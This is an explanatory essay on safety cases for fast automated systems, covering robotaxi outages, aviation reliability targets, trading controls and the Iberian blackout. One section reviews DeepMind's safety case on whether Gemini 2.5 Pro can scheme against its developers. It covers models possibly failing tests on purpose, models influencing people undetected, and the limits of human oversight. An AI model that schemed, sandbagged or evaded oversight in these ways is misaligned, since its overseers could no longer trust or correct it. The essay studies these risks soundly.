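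California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later, partly because it believed the company had withheld information about the dragging. Cruise recalled 950 cars and changed their software so that they would stay still after similar collisions. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine for submitting a false report to federal regulators, and that December General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business.

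### Waymo: when every car asks for help

Staying still can also cause harm if enough cars do it at once. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and darkened many of its traffic lights. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had programmed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. But a car that was uncertain could ask a remote employee to confirm that it was safe to go, and it waited at the junction for an answer. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) explains that the employee gives advice and does not take over the driving.

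In a filing with the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), Waymo (2026) described how the queue developed. Some signals went dark around noon, and the cars handled them without notable difficulty for several hours. At about 5 pm, requests rose far above the usual volume, and answers took longer. Waymo suspended the service at 5:55 pm. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its cars spent time in the affected area, and Waymo recorded 1,593 stops of at least two minutes. In more than 96 per cent of these stops, the car drove on by itself. In the rest, people had to retrieve the car.

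Waymo's figure of more than 1,500 counts stops, although several accounts describe it as the number of stalled cars. Some cars stopped more than once, and Waymo adds that ordinary traffic caused some of the stops. Waymo also said that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of the outage, in a blog post published three days later, *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025).

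Even so, Waymo cars delayed one ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that one 911 dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold on Waymo's hotline for first responders.

Stalled cars also blocked each other. Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, points out that staff may have to free particular cars before others can move, which is difficult if the remote system handles each car separately.

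Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its fleet was much smaller, and they had worked during smaller outages. Philip Koopman, an expert on driverless car safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that operational management had failed, not the software in the cars. Each car behaved cautiously and roughly as intended, but Waymo had not planned for hundreds of them to need the same fallback at once.

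### A small queue calculation

Waymo had about 70 remote assistance staff on duty worldwide for 3,000 cars in February 2026, or one for every 43 cars, according to Waymo (2026). Nobody outside the industry can calculate how busy they are. Senator Ed Markey (2026) told the federal road safety regulator that driverless car companies had refused to tell him how often their remote staff intervene. The request rates below are therefore invented.

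Suppose a city has 800 robotaxis and 20 remote staff, and each request for help takes half a minute to answer. The staff can answer 40 requests a minute. On an ordinary day, each car asks for help once an hour, which makes about 13 requests a minute and keeps 7 staff busy on average. Because the requests have unrelated causes, they rarely bunch together, and the number of staff needed at any moment typically varies by 2 or 3 around that average. 20 staff therefore look like more than enough.

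Now the power fails, and each car asks for help after every five minutes of driving. The 800 cars would generate 160 requests a minute, four times what the staff can answer. A car that is waiting does not make new requests, so the queue eventually stops growing. Let *N* be the number of cars, *T* the driving time between requests, *W* the time from a request to its answer, *s* the number of staff and *h* the time each request takes to handle. Each car makes one request every *T* + *W* minutes, and the staff answer *s*/*h* requests a minute. When the two rates balance,

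*N* / (*T* + *W*) = *s* / *h*, so *W* = *Nh*/*s* − *T*

Here *W* is 800 × 0.5/20 − 5, or 15 minutes. Each car drives for 5 minutes and then stands for 15, so 600 of the 800 cars are standing at any moment. More than 500 are already standing ten minutes after the power fails. (If the formula gives a negative number, the staff can keep up and there is almost no queue.)

The ordinary calculation fails because it treats the requests as independent. A single blackout can trigger many of them at once, just as it can disable redundant sensors that share a power supply. The company cannot detect this problem from past averages, however many quiet months it has recorded.

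Three remedies follow from the formula. With 80 staff instead of 20, the queue would disappear, but most of them would have nothing to do on a normal day. If the company sent the cars data about the blackout, and each car then made a request only once every 20 minutes, the original 20 staff could cope. They could also cope if the company removed 600 cars from the area before they became stuck. The queue in this example grows so quickly that a manager who took an hour to suspend the service would be far too late, so an automatic alarm or limit would have to start the withdrawal.

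The real outage was milder than this example. Most cars crossed most dark signals without long delays, and the worst disruption came hours after the first signals failed.

### What Waymo and its regulators changed

Waymo has adopted versions of all three remedies. An alert now warns its staff when requests about dark signals suddenly increase, so they can act sooner. Staff can also mark a region as having a blackout. Chinmay Jain, a Waymo product manager, told San Francisco's supervisors that cars with this information "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at dark signals (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). Marking blackouts is probably the most effective change, since it prevents most of the requests. It also removes a human check, so Waymo needs good evidence that its cars cross dark junctions safely without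 one.

Waymo says it has improved staffing for major incidents too, but its representatives would not tell the supervisors how many people it had added or how long its stalled cars had obstructed traffic. More staff would not help if they gave bad advice. Every company Senator Markey questioned claimed its cars would ignore dangerous instructions from remote staff, but Markey's office (2026) says an NTSB investigation of an incident with a Waymo car casts doubt on this.

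California's DMV adopted new rules for autonomous vehicles on 28 April 2026, which it summarises in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Companies must answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds. Local officials can electronically close an emergency area to driverless cars, and companies then have two minutes to direct their fleets to leave it. The rules also set standards for remote staff, require companies to report immobilised cars, and let the DMV restrict a company's fleet size or area of operation. The emergency provisions took effect on 1 July, according to Digital Policy Alert.

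These rules address the 53-minute call directly, but a prompt answer does not always get a stalled car off the street. A deputy chief of the San Francisco Fire Department told the supervisors that remote staff sometimes cannot move the car even when firefighters get through to them, and firefighters then have to move it themselves.

Three days after the emergency provisions took effect, more than 30 Waymo cars became stuck in the only parking area for San Francisco's Fourth of July fireworks. KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State to Tighten Autonomous Vehicle* (2026) describes the mayor's subsequent letter to the state, which asked for proof that driverless cars can handle large crowds and changing traffic before companies deploy them at major events. The traffic and crowds had caused trouble even before the fireworks began. A blackout warning would not have helped, because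 blackouts are only one of the events that can stop many cars at once.

On 14 August 2026, regulators nevertheless approved Waymo's expansion into more of California. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) records that staff first asked Waymo how it would protect passengers during major disruptions. Waymo described its incident response teams, measures to limit disruption and messages to riders. San Diego's public transport agency had objected that stalled cars could block its buses and trams, and cited the San Francisco outage. CPUC staff replied that they could judge only the passenger safety plan, because the DMV was responsible for safe operation on the road. The DMV had approved the larger area on 21 November 2025, a month before the outage.

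An emergency exercise would provide stronger evidence than Waymo's descriptions of its procedures. It could measure how long cars wait for a response when hundreds request help at once, and how quickly the company can clear them from the road.

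## Safety cases: the evidence required before and during use

In a safety case, a developer must state exactly what is safe, in which conditions, and how each piece of evidence supports that conclusion. Describing procedures, as Waymo did for California's regulators, is not enough. Regulators need a safety case most when a system acts too fast for anyone to correct it, because they have to judge its behaviour in advance.

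### Claims, arguments and evidence

A safety case consists of a *claim* about the system, *evidence* such as test results, and an *argument* that explains why the evidence supports the claim. For example, a factory press may have a light curtain, a row of beams that stops the press when a hand breaks them. The claim is that the press will stop before a worker's hand can reach it. The argument is that the curtain is 300 millimetres from the press, and a hand moving at 2 metres per second covers only 240 millimetres in the 0.12 seconds the press takes to stop. The evidence includes measurements of the stopping time, test records for the curtain and studies of how fast people move their hands.

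Reviewers then look for *defeaters*, reasons why the claim could be false even though the evidence is accurate. For example, the brake will wear, and if the stopping time rises to 0.16 seconds, a hand will travel 320 millimetres in that time and reach the press before it stops. The manufacturer could design the press to measure the time of every stop and lock itself when that time exceeds 0.14 seconds, so that the argument still holds after years of use. A worker might also reach over the curtain, which brake measurements would not reveal.

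### From hazards to allowed probabilities

Aircraft manufacturers make their safety case through a system safety assessment, which the FAA (2024) defines as a structured process for identifying a design's risks and showing that its systems meet safety requirements. Engineers list the ways each function could fail and judge how severe the result would be. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), its guidance on the main safety rule for airliner systems, sets a limit for each level of severity.

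| Severity | Typical effect | Average probability allowed per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience to passengers | No limit |
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | About 10⁻³ (one in a thousand) |
| Major | Much more work for the crew; possible injuries | About 10⁻⁵ |
| Hazardous | A few serious or fatal injuries, or a crew too overloaded to rely on | About 10⁻⁷ |
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | About 10⁻⁹ (one in a billion) |

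A separate rule prohibits any design in which a single failure, however unlikely, could cause a catastrophe. Engineers therefore have to assume that any one part can fail on any flight.

The severity rating determines how much evidence the manufacturer needs, so an error in the rating weakens everything that follows. The rating often depends on how the crew is expected to respond. For the 737 MAX, Boeing assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. The FAA does not consider calculating the probability of crew errors feasible. Instead, pilots, engineers and human-factors specialists judge whether a crew will recognise the problem and act in time, using simulator or flight tests if necessary. If they decide that the warning is recognisable and the workload reasonable, the manufacturer can treat the correct response as certain in its analysis.

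A fault tree can therefore include a precise figure for sensor failure without allowing for a pilot who responds slowly. The FAA issued its 2024 guidance because Congress had instructed it in 2020, after the 737 MAX crashes, to make manufacturers document failure modes and pilots' response times more clearly. If a crew might not respond in time, the manufacturer has to work out the consequences and decide whether to change the task or the system. This is an improvement, but the decision still depends on expert judgement.

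### Where one in a billion comes from

British regulators derived the figure for Concorde in the 1960s. They put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and estimated that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. They wanted Concorde's systems to do no worse, which allowed one severe accident in 10 million hours. To avoid adding up every hazard, the regulators later assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 possible catastrophic failures and gave each an equal share:

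10⁻⁶ × 1/10 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour

The starting figures were rough, and the number 100 was chosen for convenience. The FAA keeps the limit because aircraft designed to it have had an acceptable safety record. The agency does not treat the limit as a target for the accident rate, and it will not accept a calculated value of 10⁻⁹ if experience shows that the failure can happen.

The chance of a catastrophic failure grows with the size of the fleet, even when the limit for each aircraft is one in a billion (10⁻⁹) per hour. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each with that failure rate, would have about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure in 30 years. If each aircraft had 100 possible catastrophic failures, each at the limit, the expected number of catastrophes over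 the same period would be about ten.

### A fault tree with a shared cause

Engineers check a design against the limit by drawing a *fault tree*, with the catastrophe at the top and the failures that could cause it below. An AND gate joins failures that must all happen, and engineers multiply their probabilities if the failures are independent. An OR gate joins failures when any one of them is enough, and engineers add their probabilities, which is accurate enough when the numbers are small.

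Suppose an aircraft becomes uncontrollable if it loses both of its flight control channels. Each channel fails once in 100,000 hours, and a typical flight lasts five hours. The tree has an OR gate at the top with two branches:

1. **Both channels fail independently.** Each has a 5 × 10⁻⁵ chance of failing during the flight, so the chance that both fail is 2.5 × 10⁻⁹. Dividing by five hours gives 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ per flight hour.
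2. **One fault disables both.** The channels share a cooling fan, and the fan fails badly enough to overheat both of them once in 100 million hours, or 10⁻⁸ per flight hour.

The total is about 1.05 × 10⁻⁸, ten times the limit, and failure of the fan accounts for 95 per cent of it. An engineer who left out this common-cause failure would have calculated a total of half the limit and approved the design.

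The manufacturer would normally have to give the channels separate cooling, not just a more reliable fan. The FAA does not allow a single failure to cause a catastrophe, and it counts several failures as one unless engineers can show that the failures are independent. To find other shared causes of failure, engineers also inspect each zone of the aircraft for equipment that could damage its neighbours, study outside events such as bird strikes and burst tyres, and look for shared mistakes in design or maintenance.

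Hidden failures can distort the calculation just as much. Suppose the second channel is a backup that gives no sign when it fails, and mechanics test it every 1,000 hours. On average it has been running for 500 hours since the last test, so there is a 0.5 per cent chance that it has already failed. The first channel fails once in 100,000 hours, so the combined rate is 5 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. That is a hundred times the rate for two channels that the aircraft tests before every flight. The FAA wants manufacturers to eliminate hidden failures where practical. For those that remain, it accepts a limit of 1 in 1,000 on the failure rate multiplied by the time between tests, which here means a test every 100 hours. The combined rate would then be 5 × 10⁻⁹ per hour, which is still too high, so this backup would need even more frequent tests.

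### Development rigour

Engineers get hardware failure rates from tests and service records, but a software error is present from the start and causes a failure whenever an input triggers it. They therefore have no comparable figure for software to enter in the fault tree. The FAA instead accepts *development assurance*, which is planned work to find and correct errors in the requirements, design and code. Developers have to do more of this work when the possible effects of a failure are worse.

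The usual standard for aircraft software is DO-178C. It has 71 objectives for software whose failure could be catastrophic and 26 for software whose failure would be minor. At the strictest level, people other than the developer must check many of the results, and tests must show that every condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Suppose a stall warning sounds if the aircraft is airborne and either its angle of attack is too high or its speed is too low. These three yes-or-no conditions have eight combinations, but four well-chosen tests can show that each condition matters.

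Such tests can reveal a condition that the programmer omitted or implemented incorrectly, but not that the requirement itself was wrong, as it was for the 737 MAX's single-sensor design. They also do not produce a failure probability. DO-178C gives no guidance on models that predict reliability from development data. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes its explanation that the available methods "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed".

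### Why testing cannot show one in a billion

Developers could instead try to measure the failure rate by running the finished system. If the true rate is *λ* failures per hour, the chance of seeing none in *T* hours is e^(−*λT*). This falls to 5 per cent when *λT* is about 3. After *T* hours without a failure, testers can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence only that

*λ* < 3/*T*

Supporting a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour would take 3 billion hours of operation without a failure, which is about 340,000 years for one unit or 340 years for a thousand. A year of failure-free operation by one unit supports a rate below about one failure in 2,900 hours.

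Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), examined methods that engineers had hoped to use to measure the reliability of such software. One was to fix errors as they appeared and extrapolate the improvement. In an earlier experiment, the chance that a program failed on a given input fell from 98 per cent after the first fix to less than 0.1 per cent after the sixth. Butler and Finelli extended that trend to a flight control program that processes ten inputs a second and must have no more than a one in a billion chance of failing in ten hours. They calculated that programmers would have to remove 23 errors, and that the last would take 340,000 years of testing to find.

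Another hope was to run several separately written programs and multiply their failure rates to estimate how often they would all fail together. Knight and Leveson's 27 programs had already failed together far more often than chance would predict. Butler and Finelli added that no experiment could justify assuming that very reliable programs fail independently. If two programs each fail once in 100,000 hours, and the failures are independent, they will fail together about once in 10 billion hours. If the true rate were once in 10 million hours, researchers could test them for 100 years and would probably never see a joint failure, so they might report the system as a thousand times safer than it was.

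Butler and Finelli did find an exception, a system that receives an input only once a month and that testers can check in a tenth of a second. Testing it at the required failure rate would take an average of 16 days to show one failure. This doesn't help with flight controls, but it matters for a reactor's protection system, which rarely has to act. If the simulated emergencies resemble real ones, 30,000 of them without a failure would support a claim of less than one failure in 10,000 demands.

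Littlewood and Strigini concluded that if an observer knows only that a system has run for some period without failing, such as 1,000 hours, there is just an even chance that it will run for the same length of time again without a failure. Much greater confidence is justified only if the observer had good reasons for it before the test began.

A developer's good record provides limited reassurance about its next product. If a company has used the same method on ten products and all ten met their targets, Littlewood and Strigini would put the chance that the eleventh fails to meet its target at 1 in 12, for an observer who starts with no other knowledge. The calculation assumes that the new product closely resembles the old ones, and engineers have no agreed way to measure how similar two programs are.

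### Design assurance, proof and service history

Supporters of development assurance reply that if nobody can measure such a low failure rate, regulators are right to judge software by the care taken in developing it. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, which looks back at the debate, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) acknowledge that others had used their arguments to defend this position. They agree that good practice is a sensible way to build software, but see little hard evidence of how much each practice reduces failures. They would prefer regulators to admit their limited confidence, reject the system, or openly set a weaker requirement as a political decision about acceptable risk.

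Ashmore (2014) takes a middle position in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, arguing that developers can usefully quantify software reliability in at least some cases. Standards are unlikely to require this because it will not always be practical, so a developer who only follows the standard may miss a chance to reduce risk.

Mathematical proof can cover every input, which no test programme can. But Johnson and Butler's *Design for Validation* argues that proof is practical only if engineers design the system to suit it. A proof may contain a mistake, and it applies to a description of the system, not the system itself. The proofs about ACAS X, for example, assume that pilots respond within a set time. Littlewood and Strigini noted in 2011 that nobody was recording how often "proved" properties later turned out to be false, which would be the most direct evidence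 of how far to trust such proofs.

Careful development and proof are both meant to eliminate all errors, so Littlewood and Strigini suggest treating them as evidence that the software may be perfect. Suppose assessors are 99 per cent confident that a program has no dangerous errors, and believe that it would fail once in 100,000 hours if they were wrong. The overall failure rate is then 1 per cent of 10⁻⁵, or 10⁻⁷ per hour. To reach 10⁻⁹, they would need to be 99.99 per cent confident. The calculation accounts for the assessors' doubt, but they still have to justify the 99 per cent.

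Service history is the strongest argument for aviation's approach. Airliners have flown for decades with software built under DO-178 and its successors, and investigators have rarely, if ever, blamed a fatal crash on code that departed from its requirements. But the record covers mostly older designs, and it cannot confirm the 10⁻⁹ figure for any single design. The A330 and A340 had flown 28 million hours when investigators found the flaw behind the Qantas 72 accident. Even without that accident, 28 million hours would have supported only a claim that the rate was below about one in 9 million hours.

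Faster computers let developers simulate far more operation than was possible in 1993. Littlewood and Strigini point out that the main doubt then becomes whether the simulator is realistic and whether the program that checks the test results is correct. Some requirements have also become stricter. Designers of the protection system for Britain's Sizewell B reactor had to show a failure probability of 10⁻⁷ per demand, while designers of the system for a proposed later reactor had to show 10⁻⁹.

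Aviation's limit is best treated as a rule for designing aircraft, because nobody has measured it. To meet it, engineers have to add channels, separate them and look for shared causes of failure. The resulting calculation is reasonably good evidence about hardware, but for software it mostly shows how seriously the developer took the hazard.

### How finance certifies its own controls

Under the SEC's Rule 15c3-5, a broker must review the effectiveness of its market access controls at least once a year and keep a record of the review. The chief executive must then certify that the controls comply with the rule and that the review took place. Trading firms do not have to show that the probability of a catastrophic order is below a set limit. The broker must normally keep the controls under its direct and exclusive control, so it can't leave them to a customer whose orders it passes on.

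The EU's RTS 6 requires firms to test an algorithm away from the live market before using it, and to release it with limits such as caps on the number of instruments it trades and the value of its orders. Once a year, firms must assess their trading systems, governance and emergency plans. The firm's risk managers write a validation report, its internal auditors (if it has any) check it, and senior managers approve it. Firms must also stress-test their systems with twice the highest number of messages and twice the highest trading volume of the previous six months.

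These duties show that controls exist, that someone has looked at them recently and that a named person will answer for them, but they provide much less evidence that the controls will work. The SEC found that Knight Capital's certificate for 2012 did not state that its controls complied with the rule. At Citigroup in London, staff loosened a price limit in March 2020 and nobody reviewed it before the accident of May 2022, a period long enough for two annual reviews. A stress test might not have exposed either weakness, because it checks whether a healthy system can handle heavy traffic.

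A year without a serious trading accident is also weak evidence that a firm's system is safe. By the same 3/*T* rule, the system could still cause three such accidents a year on average. Knight's abandoned program, for example, had been harmless for nine years before the accident.

Self-assessment suits finance in some ways. Firms change their software constantly, and a certification process that took years would leave them with outdated controls. Their own staff know the systems best. A trading failure also usually causes financial losses rather than deaths, so regulators can tolerate some failures and learn from them. But regulators who act mainly after an accident learn about a weakness once it has done damage, and a firm that writes its own assessment has a motive to overlook problems. Aviation has the same conflict of interest, since the FAA delegated much of the work of certifying the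 737 MAX to Boeing employees.

An outside reviewer could strengthen finance's approach by testing the controls against deliberate faults. For example, the reviewer could make a router in a test system send the same order repeatedly and measure how many copies get through before something stops them. The firm could then compare the result with the loss it can afford.

### Standards for learned components

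Software developers who follow DO-178C trace each requirement to the code that carries it out. They cannot do this for a neural network that recognises runways, because no particular group of its millions of parameters is responsible for recognising a wet runway at dusk. Coverage tests also lose much of their value, because processing a single image can run almost every line of the network's code.

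Developers have to rely on data, and show that their training and test images represent the conditions the system is designed for. Suppose a network finds the runway in 30,000 recorded approaches without a mistake. If those approaches are a fair sample of real ones, the developer can be 95 per cent confident that the network misses fewer than one runway in 10,000. Airlines worldwide operate roughly 100,000 flights a day, so a network that missed one in 10,000 would miss about ten runways a day if every flight used it. The developer could add an independent run-time monitor and base much of the safety case on that, as long as the monitor doesn't use the same camera.

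Aviation standards for such systems are still being developed. SAE International, an American engineering standards body, and its European counterpart EUROCAE formed a joint committee on the subject in 2019. SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021) set out what a standard would need. The committee's main document, numbered ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe, is meant to guide the development and certification of aircraft equipment that uses machine learning. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft until mid-September 2025. Slides from SAE International and EUROCAE in August 2025 gave a publication target of June 2026, but EUROCAE lists the document as a draft with a target of 31 December 2026. Regulators must also accept the standard before manufacturers can rely on it.

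EASA, the European aviation regulator, sorts AI systems by how much they leave to people. Level 1 systems assist a person, Level 2 systems work with a person as a team, and Level 3 systems act much more independently. In November 2025, EASA proposed its first detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, which cover only Levels 1 and 2. A neural network that chose and flew an emergency manoeuvre in less than a second would probably belong in Level 3. Developers therefore have the least guidance for the decisions that are hardest for people to supervise.

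### Safety cases for driverless cars

Developers of driverless cars can use UL 4600, a standard first published in 2020 for judging the safety of autonomous products. It calls for a safety case and lists the subjects the case must address, but it leaves the choice of methods and acceptable risk largely to the developer. It is voluntary unless a regulator or customer requires it.

UL 4600 also has developers choose *safety performance indicators*, measurements that would show during use that a claim is false. Suppose a company claims that its cars pass cyclists with less than a metre of clearance no more than once in 10,000 encounters. If its cars do so 50 times in 100,000 encounters, the claim has failed, even if nobody has been hurt. The company then has to correct the cars or the safety case. Because near misses are more common than crashes, the company can learn from them without waiting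 for a crash.

Driverless vehicles have a lower required reliability than aircraft, which makes direct evidence more realistic. The EU's 2022 rules for approving them suggest an indicative limit of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation. To show with 95 per cent confidence that it meets this limit, a fleet would need to run for 30 million hours without a death. A thousand cars running day and night would take about three and a half years to cover that.

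A company can collect that evidence only after it has put many cars on the road, so the first approval has to rely on simulation, track tests and argument. Companies also change the software often, and after each change they have to show why hours driven by the old version still count as evidence. Littlewood and Strigini described the same problem of similarity.

### An outside review of a DeepMind safety case

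AI companies have begun to write safety cases for their models. In 2025, Google DeepMind published one claiming that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by *scheming*, or secretly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. DeepMind argued that to do this, a model would need both the stealth of a highly skilled human and enough *situational awareness* to understand and exploit its own circumstances. It tested for both abilities and concluded that the model did not have them.

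In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) examined DeepMind's argument with methods from safety engineering. The six reviewers each spent about a day a week on it for three months and had little contact with DeepMind. They praised the company for publishing a clear argument and its tests, but found important gaps. For example, DeepMind had not defined "severe harm" or explained which staff would use the model and for what.

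The tests supported a narrower claim than DeepMind made. Nine of the eleven tests of situational awareness were versions of the same task, in which the model had to notice that it could not succeed without changing a configuration file. A model might also fail on purpose or because it used the tools badly. The reviewers judged the results moderate evidence that the model could not do the tested tasks, but weak evidence that it lacked the dangerous abilities in real use. They added that systems able to cause severe harm typically need failure probabilities around 10⁻⁹, which testing alone cannot establish.

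The reviewers' challenge to human oversight applies most directly to fast systems. DeepMind had assumed that ordinary workplace oversight prevents people from causing severe harm, and that a model under similar oversight would therefore have to be exceptionally stealthy to cause such harm. Barrett and colleagues answered with two accidents in which nobody hid anything. One was Knight Capital's, and the other happened in July 2024, when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers.

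CrowdStrike is the better example because Knight's loss falls short of the $1 billion that the reviewers used as a threshold for severe harm. Both cases were accidents, so they do not show how well oversight stops deliberate sabotage. But if one careless update can do that much damage before anyone reacts, a model with the same access would not need great stealth to do it on purpose.

The reviewers also doubted that staff could oversee a model as they oversee colleagues. A model works faster and can produce more than people have time to read. Many copies may share the same weakness, as identical channels in an aircraft can. In DeepMind's own tests, models influenced people's decisions without detection 35 to 56 per cent of the time. If models help write the software that monitors them, the monitoring is no longer independent.

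DeepMind's safety case did not specify who would review the model's actions, how quickly they could intervene or how they could shut the model down. Reviewers of the safety case could not tell whether DeepMind had used it to decide on deployment or had written it as research, and they judged it by the stricter standard for deployment decisions. They also wanted it to specify what behaviour would invalidate it, because developers are trying to improve some of the abilities that DeepMind said the model lacks.

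DeepMind could answer much of the criticism of oversight by listing the most harmful actions the model could take with its actual access and stating how long people would have to stop each one. Where a person could respond in time, the company could run drills and measure how often staff succeed. For the remaining actions, it would have to show that an automatic limit works or remove the access that makes them possible.

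## When conditions leave the design envelope

A safety case covers a system only in the conditions its designers stated. The tests and proofs no longer apply outside that design envelope, but the system usually keeps acting just as fast. Conditions can leave the envelope in four ways, and a check that catches one may miss the others.

### Four ways out of the envelope

| What goes wrong | Example | Why it is hard to handle |
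|---|---|---|
| *Out-of-range input*: one value falls outside the range the designers allowed for | On Air France 447, measured speed fell below 60 knots and the stall warning stopped | Rejecting the value can remove information people need |
| *Unexamined combination*: each input is acceptable, but nobody considered them together | On Qantas 72, two false spikes arrived 1.2 seconds apart | The filter could handle either spike alone |
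| *Changed environment*: a normally correct response has the wrong effect | The Cruise car pulled over with a pedestrian underneath | The software carries out the response as written |
| *Interaction*: several automatic systems respond to each other | In the 2010 market crash, an algorithm sold more because other algorithms were trading more | Each program follows its own rules |

An out-of-range input is the easiest departure from the design envelope to detect, because a computer only has to compare a number with its limits. Untested combinations of in-range inputs are harder to rule out because there are so many. Suppose a controller has 20 inputs and engineers divide the range of each into 10 bands. That makes 10²⁰ combinations, and trying them all at a million tests a second would take about 3 million years. Engineers can instead test every pair of bands from different inputs. There are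 only 19,000 pairs, and each test covers 190 of them, so a few hundred well-chosen tests are enough. But these tests can miss a fault that occurs only when three particular conditions are present at once.

When the environment changes, the inputs may still look normal. Interactions between systems can go untested because each developer tests one system and assumes the others will behave as before.

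### Correct proofs and unanimous votes

A proof can remain formally valid even when the outcome is harmful, as with the braking proof on a wet road. The proven property may also be too narrow, as with a monitor that prevents only collisions.

Voting can fail in a similar way. Suppose a solar power station has three voltmeters and disconnects from the grid when two of them show a dangerously high voltage. If the voltage really is too high, all three agree and the station correctly disconnects to protect its equipment. But if losing the station raises the voltage elsewhere, other stations disconnect too. Better voltmeters would only make this more certain. A chain reaction of this kind blacked out Spain.

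### Why the voltage rose in Spain

At 12:33 pm on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all electricity. The blackout affected more than 50 million people, some for as long as 16 hours, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, set up a panel of 49 experts from grid operators and regulators to investigate. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) describes the event as the first European blackout caused by excessive voltage and attributes it to a combination of factors.

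Voltage depends largely on *reactive power*, which alternating current moves back and forth between the grid and connected equipment without doing useful work. Equipment that produces reactive power raises the voltage nearby, and equipment that absorbs it lowers the voltage. A power line produces a fairly constant amount and absorbs an amount that grows with the square of the current. For example, a line carrying 1,000 megawatts (MW) might produce 60 megavars (Mvar, the unit of reactive power) and absorb 180. At 500 MW, it would still produce 60 but absorb only 45. Overall, it would go from absorbing 120 Mvar to producing 15, so the voltage would rise.

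Spain had too little equipment that could respond quickly to such a rise:

- Renewable power stations absorbed reactive power in a fixed ratio to their output. A station that absorbed 20 Mvar at 100 MW would absorb only 10 at 50 MW, so a fall in output pushed the voltage up.
- Some conventional power stations, whose job was to help control the voltage, did not absorb as much reactive power as the rules required.
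- Shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power, had to be connected manually. At 12:32, only about 58 per cent of their capacity was in use.

The voltage limits also left almost no margin. Spain let its 400-kilovolt (kV) grid reach 435 kV at times, compared with 420 kV in most of Europe. Power stations had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on their age. Together, these limits allowed the grid to operate at voltages where some stations could disconnect, though each limit might look reasonable alone.

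In the half hour before the blackout, operators dealt with two periods of oscillation, in which power and voltage swung up and down across the grid. They reduced exports and reconnected lines, which damped the oscillations but raised the voltage because the lines carried less power. They had also disconnected some reactors because the voltage was too low during the swings, and minutes later they needed those reactors again to bring the voltage down.

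### Ninety seconds

The main events, in local time, were:

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12:32:00 | Voltage starts to rise in many places; large renewable power stations reduce output by about 500 MW and absorb less reactive power |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects because of high voltage, removing 355 MW of generation |
| 12:33:16 | Another 727 MW disconnects near Badajoz |
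| 12:33:17–12:33:18 | Another 928 MW disconnects in five provinces |
| 12:33:19 | The Iberian grid begins to lose synchronism, falling out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:20–12:33:22 | Falling frequency triggers the automatic disconnection of pumps and then customers |
| 12:33:21 | The last alternating-current lines to France disconnect |
| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France stops, and the grid collapses |

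A simple model shows how a small rise can run away. Suppose that every 1 kV rise makes enough power stations disconnect to raise the voltage by another *g* kV. An initial rise of *r* then grows to

*r*(1 + *g* + *g*² + …) = *r* / (1 − *g*), if *g* is less than 1

A 2 kV rise ends at 4 kV if *g* is 0.5 and at 20 kV if *g* is 0.9. If *g* is 1 or more, the voltage keeps rising until something else stops it. The owner of one power station can't calculate *g*, because it depends on every other station's settings and on how many reactors are connected. Some stations increased *g* by disconnecting at lower voltages than the rules allowed, or without the delay that would have let a brief spike pass.

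Operators had 57 seconds between the start of the voltage rise and the first large disconnection, and about 20 more before the cascade was out of control. That was too little time to connect the remaining shunt reactors, which absorb reactive power and so lower the voltage. ENTSO-E's panel recommends switching reactors automatically, and its simulations suggest that more capacity to absorb reactive power could have prevented the cascade. More inertia, the tendency of heavy spinning generators to resist changes in frequency, would not have kept Iberia synchronized with the rest of Europe's grid.

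The automatic systems that acted had different purposes:

- **Overvoltage protection** disconnected power stations to prevent damage to their equipment. It did so at the grid's expense.
- **Load shedding** cut off pumps and customers to balance a shortage of generation. It worked as designed, but its designers had prepared mainly for falling frequency, not rising voltage.
- **Out-of-step protection** opened the lines to France when the two grids lost synchronism. T&D World's *The Iberian Outage* credits protective devices with stopping the disturbance from spreading further into Europe.
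- **The direct-current link's controller** kept its power constant. It went on sending about 1,000 MW to France while Spain was running out of electricity.

### Did load shedding make the voltage worse?

The Spanish government's committee suggested that load shedding may have contributed to the blackout, according to Industrial News' *Iberia blackout caused by ‘overvoltage’ and ‘chain reaction’ says Spain*. *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026), by the American electricity research institute EPRI, also warns that load shedding can sometimes worsen excessive voltage. This is physically plausible because cutting off customers reduces the current in the lines, which then absorb less reactive power.

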